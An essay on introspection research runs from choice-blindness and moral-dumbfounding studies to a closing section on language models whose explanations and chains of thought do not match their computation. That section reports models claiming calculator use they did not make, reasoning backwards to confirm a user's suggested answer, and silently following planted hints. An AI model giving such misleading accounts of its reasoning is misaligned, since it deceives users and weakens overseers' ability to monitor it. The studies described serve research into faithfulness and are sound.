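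Antony admits that introspection is difficult to test under good conditions, because the researcher would have to know someone's real reason before asking for it. It is much easier to set up a situation where the person has to be wrong, and later researchers did this more directly by secretly replacing what people had chosen with something else. Others studied choices where they could measure what mattered to each person, and a 2025 study of this kind found that people's reports were accurate.

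## Choice blindness and moral dumbfounding

Nisbett and Wilson showed that position had swayed their shoppers as a group, but they could not show that any one shopper had given a wrong reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test individuals. They asked people to choose between two photographs, secretly handed them the rejected one, and asked why they had chosen it. An answer that fits only the rejected photograph cannot be the reason for the choice. The researchers called the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness", and others have since tried comparable tests on language models.

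### The face experiment

The experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. He had hidden a card showing the other face behind each photograph. After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter laid the cards face down and slid one across the table. This was usually the chosen face, but in a swap he slid over the rejected one and hid the chosen one under his sleeve. The faces were out of sight for about two seconds. The participant then picked up the card and explained the choice while looking at it.

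Each of 120 people judged 15 pairs and explained six of the choices, three of which the experimenter had swapped. The researchers excluded two people who had seen through a badly performed trick, which left 354 swaps.

The researchers recorded a detection if a participant showed any sign during the trial of thinking something had gone wrong. Afterwards they asked increasingly pointed questions, then described the trick and asked whether the participant had noticed anything like it. Anyone who said yes could look through the photographs and pick out the swapped ones. This was a generous way to count detections. If the researchers had stopped after asking whether anything seemed odd, they would have recorded only one extra detection.

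Someone who catches one swap will probably watch for more, so the researchers also calculated detection rates excluding the trials after each person's first detection. The corrected figures below come from Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, which reports a later repetition of the experiment.

| When people noticed | All swaps | Without trials after a first detection |
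|---|---|---|
| At once | 13% | 8.2% |
| At once or when asked afterwards | 26% | 20.4% |

On the more generous count, people noticed 36% of swaps when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked, and 20% when they had two or five seconds. Whether the two faces looked alike made no clear difference. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a swap.

### Reasons for real and swapped choices

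Some of the reasons could only have been about the wrong face. For instance, someone who had chosen a dark-haired woman might give a love of blondes as the reason. Other reasons clearly came from the original choice, as when a person looking at an unsmiling woman praised her smile. A remark such as "she has a nice face" could have been about either photograph. The reasons that fit only the wrong face are therefore the clearest evidence of confabulation.

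Raters who didn't know which choices had been swapped found the explanations of real and swapped choices equally emotional, detailed and confident. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, repeated the comparison with 80 new participants, who failed to report nearly three quarters of the swaps. This gave the researchers 163 explanations of swapped choices to compare with 228 of real ones.

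The researchers had expected huge differences between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones. If people remember their reasons for a real choice but have to invent reasons for a swapped one, the invented reasons should contain more pauses, more phrases like "I suppose" and fewer details. The researchers compared more than 30 features and found two differences. When they encouraged people to talk for up to a minute, nouns made up 8.9% of the words about real choices and 7.8% of the words about swapped ones. For positive adjectives, the figures were 4.7% and 3.7%. Neither difference appeared in shorter answers or in the recordings from 2005, and so many comparisons will probably produce a few differences by chance. The same methods found more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations, so they were sensitive enough to detect some differences.

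People may explain real and swapped choices in the same way, by looking at the photograph in their hand and naming something attractive about it. Johansson and colleagues thought this idea worth testing but didn't claim to have proved it. In a reply to critics, they said only that introspection about some decisions may sometimes be confabulatory.

That caution is right, because someone who chose a face for its eyes and someone who has only just noticed the eyes can both say "nice eyes". The comparison is good evidence that a listener can't identify the false explanations from their wording, but it provides little evidence about how many explanations of real choices are false.

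Being wrong about which face one chose is also different from being wrong about why one chose it. A participant who mistakes the swapped photograph for her own choice is answering a question based on a false assumption. She may even have come to prefer the new face, in which case "I like her hair" could correctly explain why she prefers it now, but not why she made her earlier choice.

### Jam, tea and moral opinions

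In a commentary on the 2006 paper, the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that people do not care much which of two strangers is more attractive. They also suspected that some participants had noticed a mismatch but did not want to tell the experimenter. They suggested testing moral decisions, which they expected to be harder to manipulate.

In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) asked shoppers at a supermarket stall to compare two jams and two teas. They then secretly switched the contents of the containers, had each shopper sample the preferred product again, and asked why they preferred it. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. According to the reply to Moore and Haggard, even when the choice was between spicy cinnamon-apple jam and bitter grapefruit jam, shoppers noticed no more than a fifth of the swaps at the time and fewer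 than half by any count.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested for choice blindness in moral decisions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. About half rated statements of general principles, and the rest rated statements about current issues, such as the war between Israel and Hamas or the harbouring of illegal immigrants.

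Some of the statements on the survey's first page were printed on a slip of paper that covered reversed versions of the same statements. When a participant folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of glue and came off, exposing the reversed statements but leaving the participant's ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to do so.

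The researchers then asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of which they had reversed. They left out neutral answers, which a reversal does not change. People corrected a little under half of the remaining reversals, usually saying that they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% of people accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know people's original views judged that 53% had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

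Some of the opinions people failed to notice had been reversed were strong. The average undetected reversal moved a person's answer by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People were more likely to notice a reversal when their original answer was more extreme, but they still missed 31% of reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing than anyone else. Politically active people were better at noticing reversals on current issues than on general principles.

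The survey shows that many people can argue fluently for a view they rejected minutes earlier. It is weaker evidence that they had no real reasons for the original view. A participant could see her own mark on the page, and the interviewer repeated the reversed answer in questions such as "so you do agree that…?", so she had good reason to believe she had given that answer. Many of the statements also have serious arguments on both sides, so she could defend either side without inventing anything far-fetched.

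### People who noticed but didn't say so

Moore and Haggard's suspicion that participants had noticed the swaps and kept quiet remained hard to test. Johansson and colleagues had pointed out that people were surprised to learn about the trick, and that 84% were sure they would have noticed it. It would be odd for people to say this if they had noticed the swaps.

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) looked more directly for unreported detections. They ran two experiments on a computer, one with colour photographs and 41 participants, the other with black-and-white faces and 23. Each person made 30 choices, and the computer swapped eight of them. A camera recorded pupil size, which increases when a person is surprised. Afterwards the researchers explained the swaps and asked people to pick out the pairs involved.

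| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps that people reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps that people identified afterwards | 83% | 29% |

Ten people in the photograph experiment reported no swaps while it was running, but afterwards they identified as many swaps as the others did. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One of them had reacted to the first swaps with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that", and then gave reasons for the choice anyway. Other participants thought they had pressed the wrong key.

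A person who knows that the picture is wrong and still explains why she chose it is offering a justification, like Bortolotti's Swati, rather than confabulating. With the colour photographs, most of the people who seemed blind to their choices did this.

The evidence is much weaker for faces. People could identify fewer than a third of the unreported swaps, and more than a third of the pairs they picked out were wrong. Their pupils did widen at swapped faces, including those they neither reported nor identified later. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed, but pupils can respond to things people aren't aware of, and there was no later memory of those swaps to confirm awareness.

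These results don't explain away the original experiment either. In Lund, the researchers also described the swaps and asked people whether they had noticed them, and even then the total came to only 26%. In Grassi's experiments, everyone who answered the question said yes. The card trick probably made much of the difference, because people know that computers can go wrong but have little reason to doubt that a photograph they have just watched someone slide across a table is the one they pointed to. Grassi and colleagues accept that their findings may not fully apply to experiments with such tricks, though they expect that some people kept quiet there too. They add that strangers' faces are hard to remember, so the original result may not extend to more memorable things.

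People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people very confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action. Politeness or reluctance can't easily explain this. It suggests that people partly work out what they chose from what they remember doing, which is usually a good guide but can be exploited by a magician.

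### Guided interviews about a choice

Petitmengin and colleagues thought that people missed the swaps because nobody had helped them to remember their choices. They repeated the face experiment with the photographs from the 2006 study and gave participants unlimited time to choose. Each participant again had to explain three swapped choices. For two of the choices, the experimenter handed over the photograph and asked for a reason in the usual way. For the third, the experimenter handed it over face down and began with what the researchers call an elicitation interview.

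The interviewer tries to bring the person back to one particular moment and keep her there. He asks what she was seeing, hearing and feeling when the choice began. If she starts to generalise or justify herself ("I usually like…"), he leads her back to what happened. Before asking how she chose, he watches for signs that she is reliving the moment, such as slower speech and eyes that drift away from him.

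The idea is that people take in more than they realise, and can recall some of it by imagining themselves back in the setting. Someone who wants to remember her first thought this morning will probably have to imagine herself back in bed. Similarly, someone may know that she wanted to be comfortable when she chose her clothes, but not recall picturing herself in a meeting or imagining how her feet would feel after an hour's walk.

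After these interviews, people detected 80% of the swaps. Without the interviews, the results were similar to those in Lund. Petitmengin and colleagues agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but conclude that people can become aware of it with skilled help.

The first half of their result is strong. Participants had evidently kept enough information to notice that the face was wrong, so their failure in the ordinary condition does not show that they had lost that information. It is less clear which part of the interview helped. The interview made people spend longer on the choice and let them recall the chosen face without the wrong one in front of them. A simple request to describe the face from memory might have worked nearly as well.

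Detecting a swap also shows only that a person remembers which face she chose. She could still be wrong about why she liked it. An interview of this kind might recover steps that she paid little attention to, but it could hardly recover an influence that she never experienced, and the position of the stockings may have been such an influence.

### Moral dumbfounding

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that people mostly reach moral judgements by intuition and find reasons for them afterwards. Hall and colleagues think the results of their survey in the park support the claim about reasons but fit poorly with the claim about intuition. If people had strong gut feelings about these issues, the reversed statements should have felt wrong to them.

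Haidt's best-known evidence comes from interviews that he, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy described in an unpublished manuscript in 2000. They told students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex while travelling together. She is taking the pill and he uses a condom. They both enjoy it, keep it secret, decide not to do it again and feel closer afterwards.

Most of the students said this was wrong, and the interviewer challenged every reason they gave. If a student mentioned the danger of birth defects, the interviewer pointed out that the two had used contraception. If the student said the two would suffer emotionally, the interviewer replied that they had grown closer. Many students gave up one reason after another but still said it was wrong. Some said they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding.

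Someone who defends a reversed survey answer is mistaken about what her verdict was, and easily finds reasons for the wrong one. A dumbfounded student, by contrast, knows her verdict but runs out of reasons for it. Unlike P.S. and the stocking shoppers, she finally admits that she can't explain it, and that admission is not confabulation.

Her earlier reasons are the ones in doubt. If the danger of birth defects had produced her verdict, one might expect her to change it once the interviewer had ruled that danger out. But people often have several reasons for a judgement and mention the most obvious one first. She may also suspect there is a good reply to the interviewer that she can't think of on the spot.

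In 2015 Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman raised a more basic objection. They asked people what they believed about the story and found that many did not accept that the siblings' act was harmless, even though the story said they were fine. Others held that some acts are wrong even if they hurt nobody. When the researchers excluded people who endorsed either reason, almost no dumbfounded participants remained.

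An act can also be wrong because of what might have happened. The philosopher Peter Railton imagines a brother and sister who play Russian roulette, survive and feel closer for it. Few people would withdraw their criticism on hearing that no one was hurt. A student who says "they could have ruined their relationship" is making a similar point, and the interviewer does not refute it by saying that the relationship wasn't ruined.

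Cillian McHugh and his colleagues later tried to measure dumbfounding more carefully. In computer tasks described in their 2017 paper, people could choose a statement admitting that they had no reason for their verdict. About 20% of a student sample and 16% of an online sample chose it. People gave unsupported verdicts more often when the researchers offered "it's just wrong" instead, probably because that is easier to say than "I have no reason".

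In 2020 McHugh's group replied to Royzman, arguing that agreeing with a reason presented by a researcher does not show that a person's judgement rests on it. They therefore excluded people who agreed with a reason only if those people had also mentioned it themselves. In two further studies they checked whether people applied the worry about harm consistently, for example to boxing. Few people passed all these tests, and some dumbfounding remained.

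McHugh's group is right that people can agree with a reason without having been moved by it. Nisbett and Wilson's students agreed that a passage in a novel had affected them when it apparently had not. But the new tests are sometimes too strict. Someone may condemn Julie and Mark because she fears for their relationship and still accept boxing, because she thinks boxers know the risks or sport is worth some injuries. She may also have had the fear in mind and not thought to write it down.

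Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but less common than the original interviews suggested, and how common it is depends heavily on how researchers define it. It is also weaker evidence about what causes judgements than the card trick is about whether people know what they chose. The Lund researchers knew which face a person had chosen, whereas the interviewers knew only which reasons a student had offered and which she had abandoned. They had no separate measure of how much each reason had influenced her judgement.

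## Choosing homes and films: a case where people's reports were accurate

If someone makes enough similar choices, a researcher can infer what mattered to them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues collected such choices in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), then asked the same people what had mattered. The answers were often accurate, which challenges Nisbett and Wilson's view that people have little access to how they choose.

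The five studies had 1,144 participants. Of these, 723 made choices, and the other 421 watched someone else's choices and tried to explain them.

### A hundred choices

In two of the studies people chose between imaginary homes to rent, and in a third they chose between real films. They compared two options at a time in a table of nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen and nearby traffic, or a film's plot, dialogue and cinematography. Each person made 100 choices and had to wait seven seconds before each one, which encouraged them to read the table. Afterwards, the people who chose between films had to watch the trailer for one of their choices.

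The researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not warn them that they would have to describe it. Afterwards, each person rated how much she had cared about each attribute. She also read about three common shortcuts and said how well each one described what she had done:

- choosing on a single attribute and ignoring the rest;
- giving the same weight to every attribute she considered;
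- noticing only which option was better on an attribute, and not by how much.

People can combine the third shortcut with either of the others, so there are six possible ways of choosing, including one that uses no shortcuts.

### How choices reveal weights

Suppose that homes differ in only three ways, each scored from 0 to 1.

| | Size | Kitchen | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
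| Home B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

A woman who takes no shortcuts multiplies each score by the weight she gives that attribute, then adds up the results. If her weights are 0.8 for size, 0.3 for the kitchen and 0.1 for quiet, then

value of A = (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.83

Home B is worth 0.65 to her, so she will probably choose A. If her weights for size and kitchen were swapped, A would be worth 0.48 and B 0.90, and she would probably choose B.

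The researchers work backwards from the choice to the weights. People don't always choose the option they value more, especially when the two are close, so the model turns the difference in value into a probability:

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (value of A − value of B)))

Here k is larger for people who choose more consistently. If k is 5, the woman has a 71% chance of choosing A with the first set of weights and an 11% chance with the second. If she chooses A, that favours the first set by about 6.5 to 1. One choice is limited evidence, but a computer can search for the weights that best fit all 100 choices.

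The shortcuts need their own models because they can lead to different choices. Someone who just counts advantages would choose B, which has the better kitchen and is quieter, even though A is much larger. The researchers therefore fitted all six models to each person's choices. They also tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose weights and shortcuts they knew. It recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of the simulated choosers.

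Finally, the researchers compared the fitted weights with the reported ones. If the woman's fitted weights are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 and she reports 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, the correlation is 0.99. If she reports 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4, wrongly naming the kitchen as most important, the correlation is −0.39. A correlation doesn't show whether all her figures are too high, so the researchers also calculated the average gap between the two sets. In the first case the gap is 0.13, which was also the average in the first study of homes.

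### Why older studies could underrate accuracy

Psychologists had compared reported weights with choices before, mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, but they assumed that everyone weighed all the attributes and added them up. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants chose without shortcuts. Suppose a man counts on how many of five attributes each home is better, and correctly reports that all five mattered equally. If researchers fit a model in which he responds to the exact size of each difference, they may estimate uneven weights, and his correct report will look wrong.

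Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, also point out that an analysis that assumes bigger is always better, or always worse, could find that size hardly matters to a buyer who cares a great deal about getting a medium-sized house. Older studies often avoided this problem by giving each attribute only two possible values, which limited the choices they could study.

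### How accurate people were

| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, for each person's three most important attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who named the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

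About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, so they only had to name it to score 1, but the second row shows that these people do not account for the result. The third row shows that people could usually rank the attributes they had used, though less accurately for films, so they did not score well only by knowing which attributes they had ignored.

People knew less about how they had combined the factors in their choice than about which factors mattered to them. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. People were right two to three times as often, but more than half still got it wrong.

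Accuracy also varied greatly between people, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation is noise, because each person's correlation was calculated from only nine attributes. The researchers tested whether reasoning ability, attention and many other factors explained the rest, but none of them predicted accuracy. People who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than anyone else.

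Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists forecast how well people would do in the studies of homes. On average they predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody went higher. Senior academics were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. But the full group's average forecast for the method, 36%, was almost exactly right, so they underestimated only how well people know what matters to them.

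Cash and Oppenheimer reached a similar conclusion with a method that needs far fewer choices, and which *Worth the Weight* later applied to language models. They asked people to choose from three homes 14 times, then to divide 100% among six attributes by how much each had counted. The average correlation between the reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.54. This correlation compares different people on the same attribute, so it is not directly comparable with the figures in the table. A high correlation required people who cared more than others about their commute to report that they did. A shared general theory, such as that cost matters more than the size of the plot, would not have raised it.

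The participants returned a day or two later and chose from new sets of homes. The weights they had reported the first time predicted 82% of the new choices, and the weights fitted to their earlier choices predicted 84%. Guessing would have been right a third of the time. Asking people what they cared about therefore predicted their new choices almost as well as analysing their earlier ones.

### Observers who saw every choice

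Morris and colleagues gave their observers much more information than Nisbett and Bellows had given theirs. Each observer was paired with one chooser, saw the same 100 tables, and had to press the button for the option the chooser had picked. Observers then described the chooser's weights and method, and earned more the more accurate they were. The choosers had received no such bonus.

The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the choosers. The choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the right method. So the choosers could have got some of their accuracy, but not all of it, from watching their own choices or from general knowledge. Their reports count as evidence of awareness by the standard Nisbett and Wilson proposed.

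The choosers may still have relied on private facts about themselves, and Morris and colleagues consider two versions of this explanation:

- Choosers may have remembered similar choices from their own lives. If so, people with more experience of choosing homes or films should have been more accurate, but they weren't. The tables were also unlike ordinary house-hunting.
- Choosers may have had theories about themselves. Someone from Manhattan, for example, might guess that she is unusually willing to give up space for a good location. Observers of a similar background should then have guessed better, but similarity explained only about 1% of the differences in their accuracy.

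The second reply is weaker than the first. A woman may hate small rooms because she shared one with three sisters, and an observer of the same age, race and gender would not know that. The observers also couldn't see where the chooser looked. If she always looked first at the row for size, she could have inferred that size mattered to her.

One way to exclude such explanations is to change how people choose and see whether their reports change too. Carlson, Zoh and colleagues (2023) did something close to this in *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, with five experiments and 2,191 people. They compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes with what their choices revealed. When the researchers shifted people's preferences about helping others, their reports changed accurately too. Reports based on a fixed theory about oneself would not have changed, although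 people might have changed their reports because they noticed they were choosing differently.

In the same experiments, people whose motives did not match their own standards tended to misreport how much they wanted to help others. Few people have a standard for how much they should care about a home's kitchen, so homes and films may be easier to report on honestly than choices that affect how people see themselves.

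### How far the result reaches

The researchers asked only about what was listed on the screen, and did not plant a hidden influence such as the position of the stockings. They shuffled the homes and the attributes, and excluded anyone who chose the option on the same side more than 80% of the time. If position still affected some close choices, its effect would have counted as noise in the analysis. A participant could therefore have reported all nine weights perfectly and still been wrong to say that position had no effect on their choices.

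The stocking study and this one are compatible because the shoppers failed to mention an influence they had no reason to think about, while the people choosing homes reported on influences they had been reading about for 100 rounds.

So many rounds may also have encouraged simple rules. Cash and Oppenheimer make this criticism of older studies that asked for more than 100 choices, and it applies here too. Someone who gets tired of comparing nine attributes may decide to take the larger home every time. She would then be reporting a rule she had consciously adopted, so she should be accurate even if, as Ericsson and Simon argue, people can accurately report only what they attended to. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people who used several attributes were also accurate.

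Morris and colleagues regard their figures as lower limits, because correct reports will tend to look wrong when people choose in ways the models don't capture. This is reasonable for the task they studied. But people may be less accurate in everyday life, where nobody lists the attributes for them and some influences are harder to notice. The studies also didn't cover why people cared about the attributes they did. A man may know that he chose a home for its size without knowing that his brother's new house had made him want more space.

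### Failures of attention

In a well-known experiment, people busy with a task failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. They could easily have seen it if they had been paying attention. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, suggests that people miss some of their own mental processes in the same way and could learn to notice them.

Suppose someone judges how common murder is by how easily she can think of examples. She may not notice that she is doing this, but Morris thinks she might if she paid attention. He doesn't expect anyone to become aware of how memory retrieves the examples, or of the early stages of vision. If he is right, Nisbett and Wilson's experiments show what people miss without training, but they don't show that people are unable to notice it.

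The idea is common in therapy and meditation, where many people say they have become aware of thoughts they used to overlook. Morris admits that such reports are not good evidence, because people could be mistaken about this too. A few experiments give the idea some support. In one, people could accurately report their automatic likes and dislikes once researchers told them to attend to these reactions. The guided interviews that helped people detect swapped photographs are another example. These experiments don't show that attention made an unconscious process conscious, because it may have helped people make better inferences instead.

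According to Morris, a proper test needs three steps:

1. Researchers direct people's attention to a particular process, or train them to attend to their thoughts in general.
2. They check whether people's reports now agree better with independent evidence about the process.
3. They show that the improvement did not come from better guessing.

He suggests testing this on the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like something more after seeing it repeatedly. People usually deny that familiarity has influenced them. If they admitted its influence after a meditation course, that would be some evidence for his proposal, because such courses don't normally teach people about the effect.

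In a more demanding version of this test, people see all the repetitions of one item before moving on to the next, and the effect disappears. Someone who could observe the process would say that repetition hadn't influenced her, while someone relying on a theory that familiarity breeds liking would probably still say that it had.

Researchers could also use the task with homes and films, training both choosers and observers and then checking whether the choosers' reports improved more. If the training only made people better at guessing, both groups should benefit.

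A failure would be harder to interpret. Morris says it is hard to attend to one's own thoughts, because they pass in a fraction of a second and people easily slip into theorising about themselves. So a supporter could always say that the training was too short.

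## Language models that explain their own answers

A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It processes all the text so far, gives every possible next token a probability, adds one of these tokens to the text and starts again. During training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside the model until the model predicts existing text well, then adjusts them further so that the model writes answers people find helpful. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

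When a user asks a language model how it reached an answer, the model writes the explanation the same way it wrote the answer. It learned to write explanations partly from texts in which people explain how they add, diagnose or judge. Nothing in this process guarantees that the explanation matches the calculation that produced the answer.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method schools teach.

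The researchers found something else inside the model. It had worked along two paths at once:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. It treated the sum as something near 36 plus something near 60, and arrived at roughly 92.
- The other path found the last digit. It combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9, and arrived at a number ending in 5.

Together, the two paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. On its own, an estimate of 92 could mean 91 or 94, and a last digit of 5 fits 85 and 105 as well as 95.

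The model's explanation was partly faithful. It included the right numbers, and adding 6 and 9 was a step in the actual calculation. But the researchers found no carried 1 and no separate sum of the tens, and the explanation left out the estimate.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two kinds of learning. The model learned to add through whatever adjustments made its predictions more accurate, and it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. An outsider who knew only school arithmetic would have given the same explanation, so by Nisbett and Wilson's standard it is not evidence that the model had any access to its own calculation. "How did you get that?" can also be a request for a method that shows 95 is right, and the school method does show that. In that case, the model's answer is a justification, like the one Bortolotti's Swati gave for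 her stockings.

### Tracing and testing the two paths

The researchers could not simply read the calculation off the model's activations, the numbers that carry its intermediate results. A single unit in the network usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so its activity is hard to interpret. They used a longer procedure:

1. They trained a "replacement model" that imitates much of the original's internal activity with 30 million simpler units, called features. Only a few features are active at any moment.
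2. They looked at which texts activate a feature and gave it a label. For arithmetic, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated each feature.
3. For a particular prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer. They dropped the minor contributions and grouped features with similar roles.
4. They then changed the activity of a group of features in the original model, to see whether its output changed as their diagram predicted.

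The last step is like changing the postcode on a loan application. One simple test used the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". If the model reaches that answer by first identifying Texas, then replacing the Texas features with California ones should change the answer. The replacement changed it to "Sacramento".

The researchers' test for addition used a list of scientific references. The model had to predict the year of one article, from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. The features that combine a 6 with a 9 were active here too, although nobody had asked for a sum. When the researchers replaced them with features that combine a 9 with a 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

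This is strong evidence that these features supply the last digit, but it doesn't test the path that estimates size. The method could also easily miss something, because the replacement model imitates the original imperfectly and the researchers fill the gaps with correction terms they cannot interpret. They also take as given which parts of the earlier text the model draws on, so they can't explain why it draws on them. So the absence of a carried 1 from their diagram is weaker evidence than the presence of the two paths.

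Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from these successes. The addition case shows that a model can misdescribe its own calculation, but not how often models do so.

Kantamneni and Tegmark give a different account of addition in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three mid-sized models and found that the models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by a method like turning the hand of a clock, where five hours after nine is two. Neither account much resembles carrying the one, and the two may be compatible, because a helix both climbs and repeats and so could represent a number's rough size and its last digit together.

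### Reasoning before the answer

The model explained its answer to 36 + 59 after giving it, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, because the model processes everything it has already written.

A language model's explanation of its answer doesn't always match how it reached that answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced three chains of thought in the same model. In one, the model was asked for the square root of 0.64, and it really did derive its answer from the square root of 64. When the researchers suggested wrong answers in the prompt, the model sometimes wavered but still gave the right one.

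In the other two, it had to work out the cosine of 23,423, which it could not do directly. In one of them, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation and concluded that it was probably guessing.

The other time, the prompt said that the user had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The model divided 4 by 5, wrote 0.8 as the cosine, and then multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The written steps look like an independent calculation that confirms the user's answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the chain of thought changed to reach the new one. When they suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8.

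The same model can therefore write a faithful chain of thought for one problem and an unfaithful one for another. All three examples look like ordinary working, and only the mention of a calculator would make a reader suspicious.

### Planted cues

Tracing a model's calculation is slow and often fails, so most researchers test chains of thought using only the model's inputs and outputs. They add a cue to the prompt, check that it changes the model's answers, and see whether the chain of thought mentions the cue.

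Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turpin's team reordered the options in multiple-choice examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for a new question. When it was the wrong answer, they still wrote detailed reasoning to support it and never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on one set of tasks.

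Researchers can summarise the results of such a test as a rate:

acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the cue ÷ answers that the cue changed

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions, first without a hint and then with one. If 40 answers change, and the model's reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those cases, the model has acknowledged the hint 25% of the time. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's awareness ratio, except that a tester can rerun the same model to see which answers change with the hint. The tester still can't be sure which changes the hint caused, because models usually pick their tokens partly at random and some answers would have changed anyway.

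In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers added hints such as "the answer is C" to the prompt. The models usually gave the suggested answer, often when they would have answered differently without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

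A study by Chua and Evans in the same year found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training in reasoning, mentioned them only 7% of the time. This gap suggests that training in reasoning can make chains of thought more informative. The difference between 39% and 59% for R1 shows that the rate also depends on the cues and the scoring, so no single figure describes how faithful a model is.

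Zaman and Srivastava have cautioned that tests of this kind can overstate unfaithfulness. A model might rule out two of four options by sound reasoning, then use the hint to choose between the other two. If its chain of thought describes only the first step, it is incomplete but accurate about that step. The tests can also overstate faithfulness. Barez and colleagues accept that a model could mention every hint and still leave out other causes. A model that mentions a hint may also only be repeating something conspicuous in its prompt. An observer control, in which a second model reads the prompt and the answer and guesses what influenced the first, would help with this problem.

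### The argument that chains of thought are not explanations

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's output unless someone has checked it by other means. They say a faithful one must identify all the important causes of the output and correctly describe how they led to it, but need not report every internal calculation.

They divide this into four criteria and illustrate some of them with a triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres. The model works out that the third side is 13 and adds the three sides to get 30.

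- Causal relevance: each step matters. If someone could replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step was idle.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the reasoning. If the prompt contains the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" and the model copies 32 without mentioning it, the answer came from somewhere else.
- Completeness: the reasoning leaves out no important cause.
- Soundness: the reasoning follows proper standards, such as those of logic.

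The last criterion, soundness, doesn't belong with the others. A model that makes a mistake and reports it accurately has given a faithful account of bad reasoning, as Bortolotti's Sylvia did when she explained her choice of stockings. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not a strict requirement, but then call all four criteria jointly necessary.

Their evidence includes the planted-cue tests and the case of 36 + 59. They add a third kind of failure, in which a model makes an error in its reasoning and later corrects it without saying so. For instance, it might give a triangle's third side as 16, then use 13 a few lines later and get the right perimeter. Following the written steps would give the wrong answer, so something outside those steps must have produced the right one.

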